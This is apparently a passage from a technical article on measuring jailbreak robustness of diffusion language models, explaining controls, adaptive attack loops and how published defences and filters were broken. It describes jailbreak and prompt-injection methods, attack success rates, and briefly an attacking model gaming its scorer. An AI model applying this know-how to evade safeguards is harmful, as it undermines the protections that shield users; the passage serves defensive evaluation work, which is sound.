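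They expected unusual architectures to need their own version of the test. For a diffusion language model, one could train a copy that keeps its refusals except under some ordinary condition that the attack should be able to find. If the attack can't find this gap, its failure against the original model shouldn't count as evidence that the original has no gaps. Passing the test is weaker evidence about an attack than failing it, since the gaps that safety training leaves by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

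### Keep the weights and change the decoding order

Comparing a diffusion model with an autoregressive one usually means comparing two sets of training data and two rounds of safety training as well. DiffusionGemma makes a cleaner comparison possible, because the same weights can write in either mode. An evaluator could run the same attack, with the same budget, on four targets:

| Target | Hypothetical ASR |
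|---|---|
| The original Gemma 4 model | 60% |
| DiffusionGemma, writing from left to right | 55% |
| DiffusionGemma, writing by diffusion | 15% |
| DiffusionGemma, writing by diffusion, with the attack refitted to that mode | 50% |

Here the conversion to diffusion lowers the ASR by only 5 points, and the change of mode lowers it by another 40. Refitting the attack recovers 35 of those 40 points, so most of the apparent protection was benchmark mismatch. Without the refitted run, the drop from 55% to 15% could be explained by either robustness or mismatch. If the refitted attack had reached only 18%, the evaluator would have fairly good evidence that generating text by diffusion protects this model, at least against this type of attack. If the ASR were low in both modes, the order of generation couldn't be the main reason, and the evaluator should look at the training instead.

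However, switching modes changes more than the order in which the model generates tokens. Only the diffusion mode lets the model use context on both sides of a token. Google also did the last stages of training in diffusion mode, so refusals in the autoregressive mode may be left over from Gemma 4. A difference between the modes could therefore come from how much safety training each received.

The modes also differ in capability, but more on some tasks than others. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, DiffusionGemma scored 97.4% by diffusion and 97.2% from left to right, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 47.6% by diffusion and 59.1% from left to right. Worse instruction following is therefore unlikely to explain a lower ASR in the diffusion mode, but weaker reasoning could, for attacks that require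 the model to work through a complicated prompt. The evaluator should also keep the thinking setting the same, because the model's scores change considerably with and without a written reasoning stage.

He and colleagues ran half of this test when they forced LLaDA-1.5 to generate text from left to right and got an ASR of 16% with GCG. If generation order were the only reason GCG fails, the ASR should have been high. Something else must have contributed, such as the model's training, its use of context in both directions, or GCG's reliance on estimated probabilities. A matching run in LLaDA-1.5's normal order would show how much the order also matters.

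### Raise the budget and the access

A working attack should succeed more often with more attempts, computation or access. Researchers who study image classifiers learned to be suspicious when it doesn't.

Attackers who have an image classifier's weights usually compute a gradient, which gives the effect of each small change to the image on the classifier's output. They change the image in the most damaging direction and repeat. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to the attacker but did not eliminate the images that fool the classifier. Using attacks designed to work around obfuscated gradients, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

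"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three causes of gradients that are unreliable for attacks: operations with no useful gradient, randomness when the model runs, and long chains of repeated computation. A diffusion language model can have all three without anyone intending a defence. It picks discrete tokens, may start from random ones, and feeds each draft into the next denoising step. Low GCG scores on such a model may therefore reflect unreliable gradients rather than robustness.

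Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reasons. The right-hand column adapts them to jailbreaks.

| Sign on an image classifier | Counterpart in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps | The first prompt of a search works better than the last |
| An attack without the weights beats one that uses them | A text-only attack beats one that uses the weights |
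| An attack that may change the image without limit falls short of 100% | An attacker who can write most of the response still fails |
| Random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails | Simply resending requests breaks some that the optimised attack doesn't |
| Allowing larger changes brings no more success | A larger attack budget brings no more success |

Published results for LLaDA-1.5 show the second sign. In He and colleagues' experiments on JailbreakBench, GCG reached 16% with access to the weights, while ReNeLLM reached 64% with text input only. Someone with the weights can also use a text-only attack, so 16% can't be close to the worst case at that access level. The gap doesn't explain why GCG did badly, since text-only attacks have also beaten it on ordinary autoregressive models, including the one that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG.

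The third sign needs some care with language models. An attacker with no limits on changing an image is guaranteed to succeed, since they can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, but a language model could in principle refuse every prompt. An attacker who can write most of the response should nearly always succeed, though partly because the judge is then scoring the attacker's own words. In Gan and colleagues' study, success on LLaDA-Instruct rose from 85.5% to 97.75% as they supplied more of a harmful answer. This is a good check that the software and the judge work, but poor evidence about what the model would write without help.

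Carlini and colleagues suggest checking the attack budget by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate still rises. If it does, the attack hadn't finished, and the original success rate was too low. If it has levelled off, more steps won't help, though a different attack might. A success rate that stays at zero is the hardest to interpret, because either an excellent defence or a broken attack could produce it.

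Attacks that sometimes succeed, and succeed more often with a larger budget, are better evidence of robustness than attacks that always fail, because the successes show that the attacks can work on the model. For example, Athalye and colleagues found two defences free of obfuscated gradients, one of which trained the classifier on attacked images. Their attacks fooled this classifier some of the time, but it still classified 47% of attacked images correctly.

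It also helps to check the attack itself for faults. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) describe six ways a gradient attack can go wrong and an automatic check for each. One failure they discovered affected four widely used software libraries, whose versions of a standard attack returned the last image tried even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A jailbreak search that keeps only its final prompt would have the same fault.

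Another of their checks looks for attacks that beat a stand-in for the model but not the model itself. The same idea applies to GCG, whose stand-in on a diffusion model is the estimated probability of an affirmative opening. The evaluator can record the estimate during the attack and compare it with the responses:

- If the estimated probability hardly rises, the optimisation is failing, perhaps because the gradient is useless.
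- If the estimate rises but the opening rarely appears in the finished responses, the estimate is a bad guide to what the model writes.
- If the opening appears but a refusal or harmless text follows, the attack has met its goal, and the goal is wrong for this model.

All three cases point to benchmark mismatch for that attack. In the third, the model may also be resisting the attack, since recovering from a bad opening is a real safety property.

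Finding none of these signs doesn't prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier and shows none of the five signs. Under a standard attack, one version of the defence raised accuracy from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than the undefended classifier's.

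That example matters for DiffusionGemma, which starts every block from random tokens. If an attack computes its next step from a single random start, that step may mostly reflect noise. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the randomness first. If the attack still fails, it probably has another fault. If it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and average over several draws.

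### Change only how the attack reaches the model

Some attacks fail because of the form in which they reach the model. Gan and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN. They first gave AutoDAN prompts directly to LLaDA-Instruct, which succeeded on 11.5% of HarmBench requests. They then used AutoDAN to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B, an open autoregressive model, and gave LLaDA-Instruct parts of those answers to complete. The attack success rate rose to 76.0%. This second method needs access to part of the response and relies on the model completing the text consistently with the words already there.

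The result doesn't depend on one combination of models. With answers from Vicuna instead of Mistral, the ASR was 70.0%. With a different source attack, the ASR rose from 9.8% to 41.3% using Mistral's answers and to 28.5% using Vicuna's. The change improved the score in all 48 tested combinations of attack, source model, target and benchmark. An attacker could therefore get a higher ASR on LLaDA-Instruct than the original 11.5%.

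But the rise of 64.5 points overstates the mismatch, because the attacker also gained access to part of the response and already had a harmful answer. DIJA has only the first of these advantages, and it scored 60.0% on the same model and requests. Access combined with an attack suited to diffusion could therefore account for about 48 points of the rise, and having an answer in hand for the other 16. This split is rough because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

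A more basic objection is that the attack may do no added harm. If someone has already obtained dangerous instructions from Mistral, a diffusion model that restores a partly hidden copy gives them nothing new, yet the judge counts the restored text as a success. Gan and colleagues scored the restored answers but not the source answers, so their tables don't show how much the diffusion model contributed.

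Their other results suggest that it contributed something. On HarmBench, when they supplied the same share of each answer but arranged the words differently, the ASR fell by 58.3 points to about the rate for plain requests, so the supplied words alone don't make a harmful answer. On JailbreakBench, however, the difference was only 18 points. The restored answers also weren't unusually harmful. GPT-4o gave them an average harmfulness score of 4.3 on LLaDA-Instruct, compared with 4.5 for ReNeLLM, which starts without an answer.

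An evaluator using this test should score three texts for each request: the source answer, the part of it that the model receives, and the finished response. Details in the finished response count as added harm only if they are correct, harmful, and absent from the source answer. The restored answer is still useful for the narrower question of whether the model will refuse, because a robust model should decline to complete it.

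The comparison is more convincing when the access level stays the same, as it did for the prepared and adaptive versions of PAIR on LLaDA-Instruct (0% and 48%). Knowing how much of that gap is real would require running both versions with the same judge.

### Check whether other researchers get the same figure

Published PAIR scores on LLaDA-Instruct differ widely even without that adaptive run. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers whose results contradict earlier work to explain why. Comparing each score with the plain-request rate from the same table partly explains the differences.

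| Study | Requests | Plain request | PAIR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvBench | 6% | 0% | −6 |
| Gan and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 11% | 14% | +3 |
| He and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 15% | 18% | +3 |
| Wen and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 0% | 29% | +29 |
| Wen and colleagues | HarmBench | 17.7% | 43.6% | +25.9 |

Gan and colleagues also list 43.6% for HarmBench, but since they probably copied it, it doesn't count as a second measurement.

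The different request sets can't be the whole explanation, because three of the rows use JailbreakBench. With 100 requests, chance could explain the gap between 14% and 18%. The 29% is harder to reconcile with the 14%, and the contrast is greater after subtracting the plain-request rates. PAIR seems to have worked in Wen and colleagues' experiments and added almost nothing in the other two. The versions of PAIR may have differed in the helper model, the number of attempts or the model the prompts came from.

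In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, PAIR's prompts had a 0% success rate against LLaDA-Instruct, 6 points lower than plain requests. The researchers built a separate test set for each attack from a sample of AdvBench, so the difference may partly reflect different requests. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence about either LLaDA-Instruct or PAIR.

Judges can cause even larger disagreements. Gan and colleagues report that ReNeLLM's attack success rate on Dream was 6.5% with HarmBench's requests, judged by HarmBench's own classifier, and 74% with JailbreakBench's, judged by Llama Guard 4. GPT-4o also rated both sets of responses for harmfulness, and its averages were almost the same, at 2.7 and 2.5. If the responses were about equally harmful, most of the 67.5-point gap comes from the judges rather than the requests. Wen and colleagues, using a third judge, reported 11.5% for the same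 attack and model on JailbreakBench.

To find the cause of a disagreement, an evaluator can start by reproducing one published figure with the original requests, prompts, judge and generation settings, then change one of these at a time. The judge is the easiest to change first if the responses were saved, because a second judge can score them without another run of the model. Agreement between studies is limited evidence, because five groups that reuse the same unsuitable prompts will all get the same low ASR.

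### From results to a verdict

The pattern of results across the tests can support one of four verdicts. Each verdict applies to one access level and one attack budget, so a model can get different verdicts at different access levels.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The attacks pass their positive controls, and the ASR stays low after refitting, in every mode and as the budget grows. Attempts usually end in refusals. | Robust so far |
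| An attack scores below the plain-request rate, garbles requests for a copy without refusals, or improves sharply when someone refits it at the same access level and budget. | Mismatch |
| A copy without refusals tries to answer but produces nothing useful, and the model also fails harmless tasks of similar difficulty. | Incapable |
| Important controls are missing, judges or studies disagree widely, or the ASR rose only when the attacker also gained access. | Undecided |

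A result of "mismatch" means the attack's score doesn't show whether the model is robust, and finding out requires a suitable attack. A result of "incapable" is reassuring only while the model's capabilities remain limited, since a larger version with the same safety training could be dangerous.

Dream's HarmBench scores look excellent. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and ReNeLLM all scored below 7%. Because plain requests scored 0%, comparing an attack with them can't show that the attack is bad.

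LLaDA-Instruct is a partial control because, like Dream, it generates text by filling in masks. PAIR reached 43.6% on LLaDA-Instruct but only 1.5% on Dream. Filling in masks alone can't explain Dream's low rate, so Dream's training probably accounts for some of it. Running the same prompts on a copy of Dream without refusals, and on Qwen2.5, Dream's autoregressive parent, would test this further.

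Dream can produce harmful answers. DIJA scored 60.5% against it with access to part of the response, without being given a harmful answer to start from. Gan and colleagues' own attack scored 76.5%, although the no-added-harm objection applies to it. Dream is weak against attackers with this level of access, and no further diagnosis is needed to establish that.

It is still unclear whether Dream is robust against attackers who can only send text. The context-nesting attack from He and colleagues succeeded on 33% of JailbreakBench requests and 14% of HarmBench requests, so the scores below 7% were not the worst case. ReNeLLM might almost never succeed, or it might succeed 74% of the time, depending on which judge is right. The easiest next step is for two people to read a sample of the ReNeLLM responses. If they confirm the 74%, Dream is weak against text-only attacks too. If most of the responses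 counted as successes turn out to be harmless, the evaluator should run the missing controls and refit the attacks before calling Dream robust so far.

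## Fitting the attack to the model under test

To refit an attack to a model such as Dream, the attacker has to study the model before building the attack. Security researchers insist on this order because real attackers follow it. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the developers have fully specified the defence, makes use of how the defence works, and accepts no limits beyond the agreed access and rules. If the developers then change the defence, someone has to attack the new version.

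*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. A good cipher has to stay secure against an enemy who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. A jailbreak test should likewise assume that the attacker knows the order in which the model generates text, since anyone who downloads DiffusionGemma knows that it works by diffusion.

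An attack can also be only partly adapted to the model under test. When researchers run GCG with LLaDA's weights, the prompts are optimised for LLaDA, but the goal is still the affirmative opening that Zou and colleagues chose for models that write from left to right. Changing the goal can raise the ASR greatly, even on a left-to-right model. JBShield is a defence that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against versions of GCG with a goal modified to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) used a different goal and reached an average ASR of 46.2% over five configurations. Its attack needs the model's weights and relies on JBShield flagging a prompt only when two separate signals are both high.

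### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by how the target reacts to it.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the prompts, or the method that produces them, and start again.

The loop has four forms, which differ in who or what makes the proposals. The figures in the table come from the experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second*, except the gradient figure, which is for GCG as Zou and colleagues designed it.

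| Form | Access | Cost | If the model doesn't write from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | About 256,000 queries per request | Needs a new goal and has to work with estimated probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to attack | Text input, plus output probabilities if the score uses them | 32 sessions of five attempts per request, plus the training | Carries over if the score depends only on the finished response |
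| Search, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts | Text input | Up to 800 queries per task | Carries over |
| Human | Text input | $20,000 in prizes for a competition | Carries over |

The order in which a model generates text matters mainly when the attack scores its prompts. When Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against two jailbreak defences, they scored each prompt partly by how probable it made a chosen harmful text and partly by HarmBench's classification of the response. On a diffusion model, the probability would be an estimate, but the classifier would work as before, provided someone has validated it on that model's responses.

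If an evaluator drops the probability and keeps only a verdict of success or failure, a near miss counts the same as a flat refusal. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search then becomes little more than random guessing, so in their search attack a second language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. Such a score doesn't depend on the order in which the model generates tokens, so text-only search is probably the best place to start on a diffusion model. On a state-space model, which still generates one token at a time, all four forms work unchanged.

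Gradient attacks are the least attractive choice even on ordinary language models. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend the other three kinds of attack.

Every form of the loop optimises for whatever the score rewards. In one experiment, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers learned nothing about the defence from this. They checked all their successful attacks by hand for such tricks, and an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model has even more reason to do so.

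### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the loop to 12 published defences in October 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| How the defence works | Defence | ASR under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
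| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

(The Data Sentinel figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of its own.)

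The static attacks of a standard benchmark had succeeded far less often, with as few as 1% getting past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% getting past MetaSecAlign. Giving the attacking model a full description of the defence also helped, raising the search's success rate against MELON from 76% with no information to 95%.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working on someone else's behalf. None of the tests involved a diffusion language model. The results are strong evidence that static tests overstate how well defences work, but only indirect evidence about new architectures.

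The results for models with no added defence are closer to an evaluator's situation. Here the static attack was a single fixed template.

| Model | Static template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5 Mini seems to be the hardest of the three to attack, but with an ASR of 75% it is far from immune, even though it looks immune on the static result alone.

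The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every scenario. The automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. Most of the participants' submissions failed, however. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any of the six models, so an evaluator who asked a colleague to spend an afternoon on it could easily have concluded that MELON was secure.

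### Adapting or just trying more often

The static template got one try at each task and the search got up to 800, so part of the gap between 0% and 75% may come from the extra tries alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested the effect of extra tries separately. Its benchmark pits language models against each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model has to keep a password secret, and in another it has to judge a research paper without being misled by forged review scores. Only the attacking model has memory of earlier rounds.

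| Defending model | ASR in the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the right-hand column doesn't show the maximum. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them won 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, and with the same limit of 15 attempts, it won none. The sample is small, but it suggests learning from failures accounted for most of the success.

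Jain and colleagues then replayed the prompts from 62 successful contests. The prompts worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials and on the other two models in 11.8%. Transfer also depended on direction. Prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but prompts that had worked on Gemini also worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. As far as is publicly known, all three models generate text from left to right. Attacks can therefore transfer very badly even between models that generate text in the same order, and a diffusion model's resistance to borrowed prompts may have nothing to do with diffusion.

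*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks on smaller open models. For each of several prompt-injection defences, it compared the highest ASR from any static attack with the highest from any of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks across the defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

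These gaps are probably too large. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but had the budget to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they picked from cases that were already vulnerable. Even a static attack would probably score higher on those 40 than on the full 420. An evaluator with the same budget problem can avoid this by also reporting the static ASR on the smaller set.

### The precedent of vision transformers

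Researchers in image recognition have already had to ask whether a new architecture was safer or just unfamiliar to its attackers. For years the standard design was the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring regions of an image. Vision transformers, which became popular around 2021, divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Several early studies found them harder to fool than convolutional networks, and some researchers attributed this to the way they relate all parts of the image.

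Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, showed that a vision transformer's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. They tested the transformer on images altered to fool a large convolutional network, and it misclassified only 5.7% to 15.5% of them, depending on the dataset. But when the attacker had the transformer's own weights, the two strongest of six standard attacks fooled it every time. An evaluator who used only the images made for the convolutional network would have reported an ASR below 16%, when the worst case was 100%.

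Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks also transferred poorly between two families of convolutional network, so the problem was not limited to transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), however, reports good transfer between models of similar structure.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for transformers. It requires access to the model's weights and exploits the ability of one image patch to influence all the others. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, correctly classified 18.7 percentage points more of the attacked images than ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, under a standard attack, but 16.3 points fewer under Patch-Fool.

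Differences in what the two attacks may change also contributed to the reversal. The standard attack can change every pixel very slightly, whereas Patch-Fool can change one patch by any amount. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested versions of Patch-Fool with limits. When the attack could shift each pixel in one patch by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, DeiT-S classified 66.8% of images correctly and ResNet-50 51.2%. With a limit of 128 levels, the figures were 14.5% and 24.6%. Which architecture was more robust depended on what the attacker was allowed to do.

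They also took care to fit the attack to both architectures. The best method for choosing a patch on transformers was not the best on convolutional networks, so they used a different one there. The same care makes sense with language models, so an evaluator who refits an attack to a diffusion model should fit the attack equally well to the autoregressive model used for comparison.

### What a standard suite can do

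Few evaluators can design a new attack for every model, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite that anyone could run on an image classifier. It combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and has no settings to tune.

Part of the improvement came from fixing how attacks measured their own progress. The usual measure gives almost no guidance when a classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, yet it can make the usual attack fail. Croce and Hein proposed an alternative measure,

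$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}},$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the raw score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. The result becomes positive only when a wrong class overtakes the correct one, which is what the attacker wants.

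Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10 points lower. Many of those earlier evaluations had failed simply because the attacks were badly tuned, and a standard suite is a good remedy for that.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack mainly for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image, and it works less well on unusual defences. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that simpler attacks did much better than AutoAttack against defences that randomly transform each image. Another defence adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), AutoAttack overstated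 that defence's accuracy by up to 10 points until the researchers fixed how it chose which attacked image to keep. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere did well under AutoAttack, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that misleading gradients had inflated its score.

Diffusion language models share some of these features that make attacks difficult, including random starting points and repeated denoising. A standard jailbreak suite could therefore fail on them in similar ways, even if it works very well on ordinary chat models.

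Croce and Hein intended their suite, AutoAttack, to be "the minimal test for any new defense" and not the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 image classifiers, follows the same idea. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate, which may come from an attack designed for that model.

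Researchers disagree about how much of the extra work can be automated. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) then presented a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable components. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more successful attacks than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences and did about as well or better on the rest. Automation can evidently do some of the work, but such a tool can only combine the components people have given it.

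### Objections and replies

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, doubt that language models will ever have a standard attack like AutoAttack. There is no formal definition of a harmful response and no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

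Cost is the most immediate difficulty, as the 40 cases of He, Wang and colleagues show. But a text-only search can be fairly cheap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach their first success, depending on the model and defence. Evaluators can also save money by running expensive attacks only on requests where the cheap ones failed.

The results also depend on the attacker's skill. Three people attempted all 29 of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used to compare humans with the search. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A language model used as the attacker may refuse to write attacks. Results on static benchmarks also depend on the skill of whoever wrote the prompts, often years earlier and for other models. Using several attackers helps. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as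 many distinct successful prompts with three attacking models as with the best one alone, at three times the cost.

Comparison between models is harder to rescue. If each model faces its own attack, a difference in ASR may only show that someone tried harder on one of them. Let $s(M)$ be the shortfall, the amount by which the measured ASR of model $M$ falls below its worst case. For two models $A$ and $B$,

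$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) - \mathrm{ASR}(B) = \big[\mathrm{ASR}^{*}(A) - \mathrm{ASR}^{*}(B)\big] - \big[s(A) - s(B)\big].$$

Comparing two models' measured attack success rates is fair only if both rates fall short of the worst case by about the same amount. Using identical prompts doesn't make the shortfalls equal. Suppose the worst case is 60% for both an autoregressive and a diffusion model, and a set of old prompts falls short by 5 points on the first and by 50 on the second. The measured rates are then 55% and 10%, and the whole difference is an artefact of the prompts. Adaptive attacks with the same access and budget should bring the shortfalls closer together, although nobody can measure them directly. It is safer to report each measured rate as a lower bound on that model's vulnerability than to rank models whose scores are close.

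Rando and colleagues also suggest making some of these problems more manageable by studying a narrower problem with clear rules, when the goal is to understand a weakness rather than prove that a product is dangerous. For example, to test whether diffusion itself protects a model, an evaluator could run the same weights in both modes and let the attacker add only a short text of fixed length to each request. The result wouldn't show the worst case for customers, but it would be much easier to interpret and repeat.

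### When to stop

A high ASR makes this decision easy. If an attack that customers could carry out works on most requests, and people have confirmed the successes, the evaluator can stop and report that the model is weak.

A low ASR gives no such signal, but the budget-doubling check that Carlini and colleagues recommend can show when to give up on a particular attack. Suppose a search breaks 14 of 200 requests within 100 queries each, 22 within 200, 25 within 400 and still 25 within 800. The last doubling broke none of the remaining 175 requests, so more queries probably won't help this particular search. Jain and colleagues ended their contests while the success rate was still climbing, so their figures hold only for 15 rounds.

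A level curve isn't enough on its own. The search that Nasr and colleagues used generally levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke every one of the scenarios on which it failed. An evaluator with a low ASR can reasonably stop when:

1. the goal of each attack suits the way the model generates text, and the attack has passed its positive controls;
2. doubling the budget breaks few or no further requests;
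3. at least two different forms of the loop have levelled off, and one of them involved skilled people;
4. the budget exceeds what the expected attackers could spend;
5. the last round of attacks came after the last change to the model, its settings or its filters.

The fourth condition requires some judgement. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack reached an ASR of 7% and needed 13 times as much computation. This could deter a casual attacker, but Nasr and colleagues warn against calling a defence secure when a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Derya and Sunar were also testing their own defence. The developers of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had done the same, so someone outside the development team should make the final attempt.

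## Designing a suite that works across architectures

To keep results comparable, a suite can use the same requests, judge and budget for every model. The attacks have to vary, because one that suits an autoregressive model may be useless against a diffusion model, so the suite also needs a rule for choosing attacks that applies in the same way to every architecture.

### Requests, access levels and attacks

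It makes sense to start with the same requests for every model, so that a difference in ASR can't come from one model getting easier requests and the evaluator can compare the models request by request. Clearly harmful requests leave less room for argument about what counts as a success. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) used 179 such requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A suite for a tutoring or customer-support product also needs requests about fraud, harassment and other misuse that its users are more likely to attempt.

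The access levels should match what the deployed product exposes. The table lists four levels, with attacks that every model should face and attacks made for particular designs. One such design is the mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

| What the product exposes | Attacks for every model | Examples of attacks made for one design |
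|---|---|---|
| Text input only | Repeated plain requests, a search that adapts to the responses, skilled people | Mixture-of-experts: prompts prepared on an open model of the same family. State-space: text meant to overwrite the model's internal state |
| Sampling controls | Repeated plain requests across the permitted settings | Diffusion: changes to the response length or the number of denoising steps |
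| Editing or infilling of the response | A fixed opening of a set length | Diffusion: fixed words elsewhere in the response. Autoregressive: an opening written for that model |
| Weights | GCG, training that removes refusals | Diffusion: GCG with a goal suited to denoising. Mixture-of-experts: switching off some experts |

Access to a model's weights is the only kind of access that includes all the others. An API, for example, may let customers change the sampling settings but not edit the response. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use DIJA on a closed model only if the provider offers editing or infilling. They expect diffusion providers to offer such features because they are useful for filling in forms and extracting structured information. Providers can change these permissions at any time, so the evaluator should check them on the day of the test.

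Some evaluations exclude this kind of access. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't write any of the response, so that their results reflect the model's own behaviour. That assumption is sensible for a text-only API, but for a model that anyone can download, it leaves out one of the easiest attacks.

A suite should report results for each access level separately instead of averaging them, because the ranking of two models can depend on the level. On JailbreakBench, the text-only context-nesting attack reached 86% on LLaDA-Instruct and 33% on Dream, while DIJA, which requires editing access, reached 81% and 90%. Dream therefore looks much safer than LLaDA-Instruct in a product that accepts only text, but slightly worse in one that allows editing.

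Sampling settings matter mostly when an attacker can try repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests. With one response per request, the ASR stayed around 20% except at the most random settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose as the settings became more random. A test that allowed only one response would have missed most of this effect.

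At each level, every model should face the shared attacks and at least one attack tailored to its architecture. Shared attacks allow a direct comparison, and tailored attacks can find weaknesses the shared ones miss. The autoregressive model needs a tailored attack too, because otherwise the diffusion model would face one more attack than it does. Struppek and colleagues found that some autoregressive reasoning models partly resisted generic openings but remained vulnerable to openings written for them.

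The evaluator should validate one judge on each model, then use it to score all the responses. Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when two judges agreed, which makes it harder to exaggerate a weakness. But this rule misses more harmful responses than either judge would alone, so a low ASR under it is weaker evidence of robustness.

The plain request is the easiest control to run at every level, and it should get as many attempts as the attacks do. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of opening with five variants of each, so they also sent every plain request 115 times. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response at least once to 83% of these plain requests. An attack that reached 80% on that model with 115 attempts would therefore be no improvement on the plain request.

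### Matching the budgets

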